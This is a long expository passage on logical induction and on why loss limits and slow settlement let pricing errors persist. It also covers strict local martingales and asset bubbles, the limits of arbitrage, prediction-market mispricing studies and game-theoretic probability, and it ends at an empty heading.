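A logical inductor can be completely certain of something false for a while. It might be sure for a few days that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but it would eventually correct the error. A reasoner who revises probabilities strictly by Bayes' theorem could not correct it, because the theorem never moves a probability away from 0 or 1.

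Early prices can also be incoherent. On day 17, a logical inductor might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, although "A and B" can't be true unless B is. The probability of A given B would then be 0.12/0.01, or 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 100% for this reason.

### Errors that bring in too little profit

Some errors never vanish, but a trader who exploits them can make only a finite total profit. These errors must be tiny once the deductive process has announced the sentence. Suppose the price of an announced sentence is 1 − 1/n² dollars on day n. A trader who buys one share a day makes at most $1.64 in total. But each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader can buy n² shares on day n and make $1 every day. The loss limit doesn't protect the reasoner from this strategy, because the trader can't lose money on these shares. The error must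 therefore shrink faster than any efficient trader can increase its orders.

Suppose an efficient program lists theorems, and the process has not yet proved the nth one by day n. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1, but not on any schedule that an efficient program could compute. If the price were always within 1/n dollars of $1, a trader could sell k shares on day k × 2^k, starting with one share on day 2, two on day 8 and three on day 24. The kth sale loses at most k × 1/(k × 2^k) = 1/2^k dollars when the proof arrives, so the total loss is at most $1. But on the day of the kth sale, the theorem is still false in some plausible world, and the trader is more than k − 1 dollars ahead there. Its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

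The error must therefore exceed 1/n dollars on infinitely many days. The same argument works for any slower schedule, such as 1/log n. This happens because the definition counts a gain in any plausible world, even one the process is about to rule out, so a reasoner has to stay somewhat unsure of theorems it has good reason to expect.

Traders can't make any profit from bad answers to questions about what would follow if a false sentence were true. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. The theorem was proved in 1994, and any statement follows formally from its negation. To bet on B on condition that A is true, a trader buys shares in "A and B" and sells enough shares in A to pay for them. If A is false, all these shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. After the process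 refutes A, the bet can't make money in any plausible world. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have no guarantee that a logical inductor's answers to such questions are reasonable.

### Patterns that take too long to find

Other errors remain because finding them takes more computing time than an efficient trader has. One example is the claim that the digit of π at position 2^n is a 7. A trader with exponential time could calculate the digit on day n and always buy or sell correctly. If efficient traders have no shortcut, a logical inductor prices the claim at about 10 cents that day. The inductor eventually corrects the price of each claim, but on any given day it still prices the newest claims by a rough statistical rule.

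The blog post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* implies a limit on this kind of delay. Exponential-time traders cannot exploit the prices on days 2^(2^n), so any lasting pattern that such a trader could find by its nth day of trading must eventually be reflected in the prices by day 2^(2^n). That is day 4,294,967,296 for n = 5 and about day 18 billion billion for n = 6.

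The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct also makes infinitely many errors every day. MarketMaker gives a price above zero only to sentences that appear in that day's orders, and there are finitely many of those, so all but finitely many theorems have a price of zero. A trader that would buy one of these theorems either has not joined yet or has not reached it yet.

### Sentences that nobody can settle

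Let A be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and suppose the deductive process uses Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute A. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor still learns to be nearly certain on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. But the price of A can't converge to $1, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't guarantee that it will be high.

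Suppose the price of A settles at 30 cents, which most mathematicians would consider far too low. A trader who keeps buying A has no limit on its possible losses, because worlds where A is false stay plausible forever. The loss limit therefore prevents traders from correcting the price. Removing the limit would not help. The daily buyer and daily seller described earlier would then both count as exploiting the market at any settled price strictly between zero and $1, so the traders could not tell a good price from a bad one.

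The limiting prices of undecidable sentences must still be coherent, so if A implies B, A's limiting price can't exceed B's. The earlier bound based on complexity also keeps these prices away from zero and $1, but the guaranteed distance is tiny for complicated sentences.

Some theories, such as standard set theory, have infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner priced each one at 50 cents and treated them as independent, the probability that the first ten were all true would be 1/1,024, and the probability for the whole list would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor avoids this. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with what the process proves, the limiting price of "the first n axioms are all true" stays above some fixed positive amount for every n, though that amount could be very small.

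### Quantities without limits

Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1 as the average price of shares in "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on. If X is 0.37 and n is 10, the first four of the ten shares are worth $1 each and the rest are worth nothing, so the average is 0.4. A larger n gives a more accurate answer. The definition extends easily to quantities between any two fixed limits, but the theorems don't cover quantities that could be arbitrarily large.

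The loss limit makes it difficult to correct prices for quantities that have no upper or lower limit. Suppose a market also sold a contract that paid $1 for every step a certain program takes before it stops. If the reasoner charges $100 and the program will actually stop after 20 steps, a trader should sell. But until the process works out when the program stops, there are plausible worlds in which it runs for arbitrarily many steps. Selling even a thousandth of a contract would therefore expose the trader to an unlimited loss, which the limit forbids. If the price were too low, a trader could safely buy, because a buyer can lose only the price. For quantities with no lower limit, buying would expose the trader to an unlimited loss instead.

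A trader could sell a capped contract, such as one that pays for at most 1,000 steps. Traders can correct the price of each capped contract, but the error in the uncapped contract's price could come from values above every cap they have examined.

Errors can also persist in sums that keep getting longer. The guarantees for sums of prices apply only when the total number of shares has a fixed limit. Suppose exactly half of a batch of 10,000 sentences are true, and the reasoner prices each sentence at 49 cents. The average error is only 1 cent, but the total price is $100 too low. A trader would have to buy the whole batch for $4,900 to make that $100. If it can risk only $1, it makes about 2 cents. As the batches grow, the theorems require the average error to shrink to zero, but not the total error.

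### Money locked in open positions

Delay makes errors much harder to correct. A trader that has spent its money on unproved theorems has to wait for the proofs before it can safely spend that money again. In the meantime, the reasoner can misprice any number of other theorems without losing more money to this trader. The limit on the trader's profits therefore limits the number of settlement periods with errors, but each period can last any number of days.

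For the constructed algorithm, one can estimate the number of periods. Consider a trader that buys one share in a theorem priced at least e dollars too low, waits for the proof and then repeats the process. It gains at least e dollars per period. The algorithm limits the gains of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars to less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, so the number of periods is less than roughly

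3 × 2^(k+b)/e.

Suppose the trader is tenth on the list, has a budget of $2 and looks for errors of 10 cents. The limit is then 3 × 4,096/0.1 = 122,880 periods, or about 123,000. If each proof arrived the next day, this would be about 337 years. But suppose the process proves the nth theorem on day 2^n:

| Period | Day on which the trader buys | Day on which the proof arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
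| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |

The fifth period ends on the last day listed in the table, whose number has 19,729 digits. The sixth ends on the day whose number is 2 raised to that power. The last of the 122,880 periods ends on a day whose number is a tower of 122,880 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Within each period, the reasoner could underprice every new theorem by 10 cents, and the trader would still earn only its usual 10 cents.

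A trader that reinvests its winnings needs far fewer periods. If it starts with $1 at risk and pays 90 cents per share, each proof multiplies its money by 1/0.9. It would pass the limit on its gains after 90 periods, but a tower of 90 twos is still unimaginably large.

Adding more traders doesn't remove the limit, because the algorithm also restricts their combined gains and losses. If the price of a theorem rises before the proof arrives, a trader can get its money back early by selling its share. But in the example, the reasoner keeps the price low until the last moment.

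The loss limit and the slow proofs together cause these delays. If proofs were immediate, the trader could reuse its money every day. If traders' losses had no limit, it could buy every underpriced theorem without waiting, but other traders could beat correct prices by doubling their stakes after each loss.

### Clusters of related sentences

Good prices can also look terrible when results arrive slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are equivalent, and all of them are true if a particular digit of π is even. The positions of these digits come from the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3.

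Counting from the decimal point, the first three digits are 1, 6 and 5, so the first cluster is false, the second true and the third false. Nobody knows the later digits. The table shows what would happen if the clusters continued to alternate and a trader bought one share in every sentence at 50 cents.

| Cluster | Sentences | Result | Proportion of all sentences so far that are true | Trader's total gain |
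|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | False | 0% | −$0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | True | 91% | $4.50 |
| 3 | 100 | False | 9% | −$45.50 |
| 4 | 1,000 | True | 91% | $454.50 |
| 5 | 10,000 | False | 9% | −$4,545.50 |
| 6 | 100,000 | True | 91% | $45,454.50 |

Each cluster contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so its result outweighs everything before it and the proportion of true sentences never settles. Even if the results came in random order instead of alternating, long runs of the same result would still push the proportion close to 0% or 100%.

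A price of 50 cents is still right for anyone who can't predict the digits. The trader in the table doesn't exploit the market, because its losses grow without limit along with its gains, and the same would be true of a trader who always sold. The earlier guarantee for sentences that look random doesn't apply, since it requires the proportion of true sentences to converge in every efficient selection. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version by considering only selections that leave enough time between sentences.

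### Deferral functions and patient weightings

A weighting describes a selection by giving each day's sentence a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes the sentence, 0 leaves it out, and 0.5 counts it as half a sentence. The weights can depend on the prices, as long as an efficient rule produces the weights and they change gradually with the prices. A weighting is divergent if its weights add up to infinity, which ensures that the selection never runs out of sentences.

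A deferral function f assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. An algorithm must be able to compute f(n) in a number of steps that is polynomial in f(n), so that by the time the later day arrives, working out its date is affordable. For example, f(n) = 2^n is a deferral function. A divergent weighting is f-patient if some constant C limits the total weight it places on the days from n to f(n), for every n:

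w_n + w_(n+1) + … + w_f(n) ≤ C.

For the clusters, f(n) can be a day by which an efficient trader could calculate the digit that settles the nth sentence. Suppose C is 1 and the weighting fully includes one sentence from the fourth cluster. It must then leave out every other sentence until there has been time to calculate that digit, so it skips an enormous number of later clusters. The sentences it includes depend on different digits, and there is time to calculate each digit before the weighting includes the next sentence. If no efficient rule can predict the digits, about half of the included sentences will be true in the long run.

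Under the theorem, if every patient selection gives the same long-run proportion of true sentences, the reasoner's prices converge to that proportion. For the clusters, the nth sentence therefore costs about 50 cents on day n once n is large enough. If the reasoner kept pricing these sentences at 40 cents, a trader that reused its stake could exploit the market.

### Average errors that keep coming back to zero

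For lists such as the clusters, the guarantee about a reasoner's average error is much weaker. Over the first n days, the average error of a selection is

(w_1 × (p_1 − t_1) + … + w_n × (p_n − t_n)) / (w_1 + … + w_n),

where p_i is the price of sentence i on day i, and t_i is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their result "recurring unbiasedness". It states that zero is a limit point of the average error for every efficient divergent weighting of sentences that the axioms settle. This means the average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but it may spend most of its time far away.

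The return-on-investment lemma rules out a lasting bias in either direction. The average also can't keep jumping across zero without coming close to it, because each new sentence has less and less effect. If every sentence has a weight of 1, the result on day 1,001 changes the average by at most about a fifth of a cent.

With prices of 50 cents, the average error in the cluster example is about −41 cents after the fourth cluster. The false sentences of the fifth cluster raise it to zero on day 2,020, when 1,010 sentences have been true and 1,010 false. It then rises to about +41 cents by the end of the cluster. It is within 5 cents of zero on only about 400 of the cluster's 10,000 days.

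Choosing sentences by their price makes the guarantee more useful. Suppose the reasoner priced true clusters at 20 cents and false ones at 80 cents. The average error over all sentences would still keep crossing zero. But under a weighting that included only the sentences priced near 20 cents, the average error would stay at about −80 cents. The theorem rules this out, so a logical inductor can't have such prices.

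### Feedback in time for the next prediction

The average error does converge to zero if the results arrive quickly enough. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "unbiasedness from feedback". Their theorem requires a strictly increasing deferral function f, with two conditions:

1. The weighting includes only sentences from days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on.
2. A program can determine whether the sentence from day f(n) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n + 1).

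This result uses the earlier trader, which stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth and closes each bet before making the next. Its bets must be far apart if the results take a long time to compute. If deciding sentence m takes 2^m steps, the trader could bet on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and so on only four of the first 65,536 sentences.

Another selection could cover days 3, 8 and 256, and further selections could cover the other days. The theorem applies to each selection separately, but it gives no time by which a selection's average error must be small. Covering all the days takes more and more selections as time passes, and the newest may still have large errors. The guarantees for individual selections therefore don't ensure that the average error over all sentences becomes small.

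If the delay has a fixed limit, the average error over all the sentences converges to zero. Suppose an efficient trader can always work out a result within 99 days. The sentences can then be divided into 100 lists, with those from days 1, 101, 201 and so on in the first, those from days 2, 102, 202 and so on in the second, and likewise for the rest. The average error in each list converges to zero, so the average over all 100 lists does too.

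Machine-learning theorists use the same division. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) considers a learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a learner's expected regret after n rounds is at most R(n) without delay, then τ + 1 copies of it, taking turns, can handle a constant delay of τ rounds with an expected regret of at most

(τ + 1) × R(n/(τ + 1)).

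For example, if R(n) is √n, the bound on regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 without delay and 100 × √100 = 1,000 with a delay of 99 rounds. The regret per round still shrinks to zero as n grows. If the delays are independent random variables with the same distribution and a finite average, the bound increases only by a factor of about log n, even though individual delays can be arbitrarily long.

Computations that take longer and longer have no such average. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study forecasters that learn to predict large computations from the results of smaller ones, and show that even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero. The clusters illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster loses points equal to the squared difference between its probability and the result. If it predicts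 50% every time, it loses 0.25 points per sentence. In hindsight, after a large true cluster, always predicting 91% would have lost only about 0.08 points per sentence. The forecaster could not have known this in advance, and the next large cluster may favor the opposite prediction.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore judge forecasters on sparse, independent selections of their predictions, as logical induction later did with its patient weightings. This prevents a large cluster from counting as thousands of separate mistakes, but it gives the learner far fewer results to learn from. Their algorithm converges to the best possible probabilities, but their bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

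The forum post *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers how delayed rewards affect learners that make decisions. It starts from the auction-based learner in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which is defined only for one-step decisions, and considers a series of decisions in which each reward can depend on any earlier decision. A hypothesis that recommends a long plan might then have to spend its wealth on many decisions before any reward shows whether the plan was good. If its wealth ran out first, the learner could abandon a good plan for the same reason that a trader with limited losses may have to stop buying underpriced theorems.

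## Overpriced assets that nobody can afford to bet against

The loss limit that rules out doubling can also keep an asset overpriced even when every trader knows its price is too high. In some standard models of finance, an asset costs $1 although anyone can reproduce its payoff for 68 cents. A trader who sells the asset and buys the cheaper copy is certain to profit in the end, but could owe any amount before then, so the limit forbids the trade.

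### Strict local martingales

*Call option prices based on Bessel processes* (Yen and Yor, 2008) defines a strict local martingale as a local martingale that is not a martingale. Informally, it is a price that is fair for anyone who will sell as soon as it reaches some ceiling, however high, but too high for anyone who holds to the end.

The net worth of the suicide trader, who starts with $1 and fits infinitely many bets into an hour, behaves like an overpriced asset. A plan to stop betting at $1,024 is worth the full $1, but without a stopping point the trader is certain to lose it.

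### The inverse Bessel process

The usual example in finance is a price that moves continuously and never reaches zero. A particle starts one unit away from a fixed point in three-dimensional space and wanders at random. The asset's price is $1 divided by the particle's distance from the point, so it is $2 at half a unit and $100 at a hundredth of a unit. *Strict local martingales and bubbles* (2011) calls this price, the reciprocal of a three-dimensional Bessel process, the canonical example of a strict local martingale.

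Suppose the particle's movement along each axis has a standard deviation of one unit per period. If the price is now x and t periods remain, the expected final price is

x × (2Φ(1/(x√t)) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At the start, with x = 1 and t = 1, this is 2Φ(1) − 1, or about 68 cents.

A trader with 68 cents can reproduce the asset's final value exactly. The trader starts with about a fifth of a unit of the asset and 48 cents in cash, then sells some of the asset as its price rises and buys more as it falls. These holdings are never worth less than zero, so the trader stays within a loss limit.

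*Hedging under arbitrage* (2010) derives the same cost for the same market in different units. Its stock price is the Bessel process itself, and the payoff is $1 in cash. Karatzas and Kardaras use the same stock in their example of arbitrage without unbounded profit. If 68 cents is enough to guarantee $1, then $1 is enough to guarantee about $1.46, which is why the certain profit in their example could not exceed 46 cents.

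The other 32 cents of the asset's price comes from a small chance that the price will rise very high. The price has about a 1 in 3,150 chance of reaching $1,000 within the period, so a plan to sell at $1,000 adds about 32 cents to the asset's expected value. A plan to sell at $1 million adds the same amount, because the price is a thousand times higher and the chance of reaching it is about a thousand times lower. Someone who holds the asset to the end doesn't sell at these high prices.

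Now suppose a trader sells the asset short for $1, buys the copy for 68 cents and keeps the remaining 32 cents. At the end of the period, the copy pays exactly what the trader owes, so the 32 cents is a certain profit. Halfway through the period, however, the trader could be in serious trouble:

| Asset's price halfway through | Value of the copy | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.31 |
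| $1 | $0.84 | $0.16 |
| $2 | $1.04 | −$0.64 |
| $10 | $1.12 | −$8.56 |
| $100 | $1.13 | −$98.55 |

The price has about a 3.7% chance of reaching $10 at some point during the period, and about a 0.3% chance of reaching $100. Selling only a thousandth of a unit would not solve the problem, because the possible loss would still be unlimited.

If the trader can lose at most $100, it has to close its position once it is $100 behind. It then has about a 99.7% chance of gaining 32 cents and otherwise loses $100, so its expected profit is zero. The gambler who had $1,023 and kept doubling the stakes faced the same kind of bet. Any limit that keeps the gambler from a guaranteed dollar also rules out this trader's guaranteed 32 cents.

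The price therefore satisfies the usual conditions against arbitrage. In *Arbitrage Possibilities in Bessel Processes and Their Relations to Local Martingales*, Delbaen and Schachermayer show that the Bessel process allows arbitrage but its inverse doesn't.

The overpricing gets worse over longer periods. Reproducing the asset's value four periods from now costs 38 cents, and reproducing its value 100 periods from now costs only 8 cents. *Analysis of continuous strict local martingales via h-transforms* (2007) shows that the expected payoff of an option to buy this asset at 50 cents falls as the expiry date moves further away, whereas an option to buy usually gains value with a later expiry.

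### Three types of bubble

Jarrow, Protter and Shimbo, in *Asset Price Bubbles in Complete Markets*, define an asset's fundamental price as the expected value of its future payments, under the probabilities that make market prices local martingales. A bubble is the amount by which the market price exceeds the fundamental price. They assume that the market is complete, which means that traders can reproduce any payoff by trading, and that it offers no free lunch with vanishing risk. Three types of bubble are then possible:

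| Type | Asset's lifetime | Why the bubble can last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possibly infinite | The price includes a value that the asset never pays out at any finite date |
| 2 | Finite, but with no fixed maximum | Every trading strategy must end in finite time, perhaps before the bubble bursts |
| 3 | Ends by a fixed date | The loss limit prevents traders from selling short and waiting |

Paper money is their example of type 1. It pays no dividends and never matures, so its fundamental price is zero and its whole market price is a bubble.

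A version of their type 2 example uses daily coin tosses. An asset pays $1 when a fair coin first lands heads, so its fundamental price is $1. The bubble also starts at $1, doubles after each tails and vanishes at the first heads. The asset costs $2 at first, $3 after one tails and $5 after two. A trader who bets against the bubble for at most ten days gains $1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses $1,023 otherwise, just like a gambler who doubles the stake after each loss. A trader who could wait as long as it took for heads would be certain to gain $1, but could run up unlimited debt first.

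Jarrow and colleagues attribute only type 3 bubbles to the admissibility condition, the rule that a trader's losses must stay within a fixed limit. The inverse Bessel asset has a type 3 bubble if it pays its final value at the end of the period. The bubble starts at 32 cents and is certain to vanish by then.

The loss limit can keep prices too high but not too low. A buyer can lose no more than the purchase price, so nothing stops traders from buying an underpriced asset and selling a copy of its payments. Jarrow and colleagues prove that bubbles are never negative. They also prove that a bubble in a complete market must exist from the start and can't return after it bursts, which they consider a weakness of the theory.

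Jarrow and colleagues prove that even the weakest loss limit consistent with the no-free-lunch condition forbids holding a short position in any asset with a type 3 bubble. This rule allows arbitrarily large debts, but the probability of reaching a debt of n dollars, multiplied by n, must approach zero as n grows. A short sale of the inverse Bessel asset breaks the rule because the product approaches 32 cents. Doubling also breaks it, because the chance of owing 2^k − 1 dollars is 1/2^k, so the product approaches $1.

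### Why would anyone own the asset?

Someone who already owns the inverse Bessel asset doesn't need credit to profit from the bubble. The owner can sell it for $1, buy the copy for 68 cents, and get the same payoff plus 32 cents. There seems to be little reason to keep the asset, or to buy it at all.

The economist Robert Merton's "no dominance" assumption rules out such prices. Under this assumption, one asset can't cost more than another that always pays at least as much. Jarrow and colleagues show that adding it eliminates type 2 and type 3 bubbles in complete markets, because there is always a cheaper way to get the same payments.

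Yan's loss limit, which grows with the stock price, leads to a similar result. It allows the short sale because the trader never loses more than the asset's current price. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Yan proved that under this limit, a market with a positive stock price offers no free lunch with vanishing risk exactly when some equivalent probabilities make the price a true martingale. The inverse Bessel asset fails that condition, so its price of $1 counts as a mistake that traders can exploit under Yan's limit.

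Jarrow and colleagues reply that the objection applies to complete markets. They conclude that if bubbles are real and Merton's assumption is correct, asset markets must be incomplete. An owner who can't reproduce an asset's payoff has no cheaper copy to buy. This defends the idea of a bubble but not the simple example, in which everyone can buy the copy.

Hulley (2010) defends these models in *The Economic Plausibility of Strict Local Martingales in Financial Modelling*, arguing that their apparent anomalies are easy to resolve with the right economic interpretation. Cox, Hou and Obłój (2014), in *Robust pricing and hedging under trading restrictions*, derive similar bubbles from a ban on short selling. They start from the market prices of options rather than assuming particular probabilities. If the only options traded are puts, which pay when a stock falls below a set price, the cost of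 guaranteeing a payoff can exceed the highest price that any suitable model gives it. They interpret this gap as a bubble.

It is less clear how many real bubbles have this cause. Jarrow and colleagues cite a study of internet stocks in 1999 and 2000, in which Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz argued that limits on short selling did not explain the alleged bubble.

### Shares that cost at most $1

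Type 3 bubbles can't occur in a share whose price always stays between zero and $1. Suppose such a share costs 90 cents and a trader can reproduce its payoff for 60 cents. The trader sells the share, buys the copy and keeps 30 cents. Even if the share rises to $1 and the copy becomes worthless for a while, the trader is only 70 cents behind. With a loss limit of $100, the trader could do this with 142 shares and make $42.60.

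A local martingale that stays between two fixed limits is always a true martingale. The inverse Bessel asset could be overpriced by 32 cents only because its price had a small chance of reaching the thousands or millions, and the price of a share that pays at most $1 can't rise that high.

Jarrow and colleagues prove a related result for any contract with a limited payoff, but they need the no-dominance assumption. Without it, the contract's price could rise above the most it can pay. Logical induction doesn't need the assumption because its prices can't exceed $1.

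The $1 cap applies to each share, not to a trader's total position. A trader with limited money can still run out before its bets pay out. This happens in logical induction when proofs arrive slowly, and it also happens in real markets.

### Arbitrageurs who lose their funding

In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny describe professional arbitrageurs who trade with other people's money. The clients can't judge the trades directly, so they look at recent results and withdraw money after losses. As a result, the arbitrageurs have the least money when prices are most wrong.

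The model has three dates. At the third, everyone learns the asset's true value, $1 in this example. Before then, some investors are too pessimistic and, on their own, would pay 70 cents at the first date and 60 cents at the second. An arbitrage fund knows the true value and has 20 cents to invest per unit of the asset. If it invests everything at the first date, it raises the price to 90 cents.

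When the pessimism deepens, the price falls and the fund loses money. Let a be the amount by which the fund shrinks for each dollar it loses. If a is 1, the fund loses only what its investments lost. If a is larger, clients withdraw money as well. The fund's money at the second date is

F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁),

where F₁ is its original money, D₁ is the amount it invested, and p₁ and p₂ are the prices at the two dates. The second price is 60 cents plus whatever the fund can still invest.

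| Fund's decline per dollar lost | Price at the second date | Money left in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 77 cents | 17 cents |
| $2 | 72 cents | 12 cents |
| $3 | 60 cents | Nothing |

If the fund still had its full 20 cents, the price would be 80 cents. In the last row, the fund has to sell everything at 60 cents, although each unit will be worth $1 at the next date. A fund that expects this might hold back some cash at the first date, which leaves the early price further from the true value.

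The fund's clients also limit its losses, but their limit depends on the asset's market price. A trader in logical induction can wait for a proof as long as its possible loss stays within its budget, but Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs can lose their funding while they wait, even if their risk has not increased.

### Caps on positions and money that has to wait

Prediction markets sell shares much like those in logical induction, usually a "Yes" and a "No" share for each event. Traders generally have to deposit the most they could lose. Some markets also cap each trader's position. PredictIt, a US political market that opened in 2014, limited each trader to $850 per contract for most of its history. Suppose a worthless Yes share cost 10 cents. A trader certain of the outcome could spend $850 on No shares at 90 cents each, but would make only about $94 before fees. Such a small profit gives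 traders little reason to research the question, and the cap keeps any one trader who already knows the answer from correcting the price by much.

Long waits make even certain profits unattractive. For months, a share on the prediction market Polymarket that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 traded at about 96 cents. A trader could earn about 4.2% by buying it, but the money would be tied up for most of the year. The opposite share therefore stayed at around 4 cents, even though hardly any trader can have thought the Second Coming was that likely.

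Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, measured this effect using Polymarket contracts listed through the end of 2025 in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven daily observations. They used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate the yearly return traders required for locking up their money. This return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on which of the highest prices they used.

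Gebele and Matthes compared prices with outcomes in 154,298 daily observations from 4,273 markets. Each additional 100 days before settlement widened the gap between price and outcome by about 1.7 cents. Adjusting for the required return reduced this increase to between 0.2 and 0.9 cents, a fall of 48–88%. Some of the estimated return may be compensation for uncertainty. They also excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining ones look safer than they did to traders at the time.

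Paying interest on traders' collateral seems to reduce overpricing. Kalshi, a US prediction market, pays this interest, and its near-certain shares stay closer to $1 than Polymarket's. But the two markets differ in many other ways, including their users and fees.

Because a bet ties up money until the event is decided, likely events are priced below their true probability and unlikely ones above it. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which uses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that prices in political markets are persistently too close to 50%, while those in short-term weather markets are too far from it. This difference fits the explanation, since weather bets tie up money for less time, but political and weather traders may also make different mistakes.

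### The same event at two prices

A trader who buys Yes on one platform and No on another can't exchange the pair for cash until both contracts settle. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for such pairs among 102,275 events on ten platforms from 2018 to 2025. They used language models to compare the contracts' wording and settlement rules, and checked samples by hand. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform. On the seven platforms with adequate price data, even the most actively traded combinations were typically mispriced by 2–4% after accounting for trading costs.

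The 2024 US presidential election was the largest case. Traders exchanged $3.3 billion on Polymarket's contract and more than $1 billion on Kalshi's, yet the prices differed by about 3 cents on average before election night and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. Gebele and Matthes treat buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi as a riskless trade, but it carried a small risk. Polymarket's contract depended on news networks' calls and Kalshi's on the inauguration, so both bets would have lost if the candidate had taken office after the networks declared the other candidate the winner. The different settlement dates also affected the return, since a 3-cent profit is excellent if the money comes back in a few days but much less attractive if it comes back in January.

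### How much arbitrage do traders exploit?

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) examined Polymarket contracts that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Of about 17,200 yes-or-no questions, 7,051 appeared at some point to offer a risk-free profit from buying both Yes and No. To estimate how much traders actually made, they grouped each user's trades into windows of about an hour and looked for combinations that guaranteed a profit. They counted about $39.6 million from all types of arbitrage, of which the most successful account made $2 million.

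They estimate that traders took only about 1% of the available profit from buying or selling Yes and No together in the US election markets. They probably overestimate how much remained, because they calculated the available profit as if a trader could buy every existing share at the recorded price. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) used records of the orders on offer for basketball games and found that the small number of shares available severely limited risk-free profits.

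Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, count only $291,424 for the same year, a much smaller total than Saguillo and colleagues found. They require evidence of a specific arbitrage strategy, such as buying shares and converting them within about ten seconds. They also exclude trades in the Yes and No shares of a single question, because Polymarket displays both from one set of orders. In a week of market data containing 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two sides, all apparently data errors. The larger total probably includes traders who bought Yes and No at different times within the hour and were at risk in between.

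Polymarket's rules also let Gebele and colleagues compare traders who can reuse their money at once with traders who have to wait. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. One No share in A and one in B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. The pair therefore pays the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes share in C, and Polymarket lets traders exchange the pair for these immediately. If the two No shares cost $1.25 and a Yes share in C sells for 30 cents, a trader gets the $1.25 back right away and makes 5 cents.

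There is no exchange in the opposite direction. If Yes shares in all three candidates cost 95 cents in total, a trader can also make 5 cents by buying one of each, but has to wait for the result. In order data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 periods of mispricing in the direction without an exchange and only 36 in the direction with one.

Traders' profits followed the same pattern. In transactions covering 32,702 events listed through 2025, and a small sample from Polymarket's earlier trading system, strategies using the exchange made about $1.086 million, while buying complete sets and waiting for settlement made $32,283. Because the payoffs are equally certain in both directions, the contrast is good evidence that traders leave mispricing alone when correcting it would tie up their money. However, profits in the two directions may differ for other reasons, and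 the profit estimates rely partly on estimated prices.

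## Loss limits in other learners and tests based on betting

Finance theory and logical induction let a trader lose up to a fixed amount. Other theories of prediction forbid debt, give bankrupt bettors a small allowance, or limit the losses of whoever takes the other side of the bets. These rules affect which errors betting can reveal and how quickly.

### Probability as a betting game

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed game-theoretic probability, which derives the laws of probability from a game. In each round, a forecaster sets the price of a share, a skeptic buys or sells any number of shares, and then both learn whether the share pays $1. The skeptic starts with $1 and can never go into debt. As with Vovk's "typical" price histories, an event is almost certain if the skeptic has a strategy that makes unlimited money whenever the event doesn't happen.

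For example, suppose a share in heads always costs 50 cents. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads should approach one half. To prove this, the skeptic needs a strategy that gets rich if it doesn't. Suppose the proportion keeps returning to 60% or more, and the skeptic stakes a tenth of its capital on heads every time. As with the logical induction trader that staked a tenth of its wealth, the logarithm of its capital has a lower limit, which after n tosses is

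0.1 × (heads − tails) − 0.01 × n.

If at least 60% of the first n tosses are heads, heads lead tails by at least 0.2n, so the skeptic has at least e^(0.01n) dollars. After 1,000 tosses, that is more than $22,000.

Because the skeptic doesn't know in advance whether the proportion will return to 60%, 51% or 30%, it divides its dollar among an endless list of strategies, each designed to profit from a different error. If the proportion doesn't settle at one half, at least one strategy makes unlimited money. The others can lose only what the skeptic put into them.

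If the skeptic could go into debt, the theory would contradict itself. A skeptic who doubles its stake on heads after every loss makes unlimited money whenever heads comes up infinitely often, so the theory would imply that heads almost certainly comes up only finitely often. The same argument applies to tails, but heads and tails can't both come up only finitely often in an endless series of tosses.

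### Random sequences

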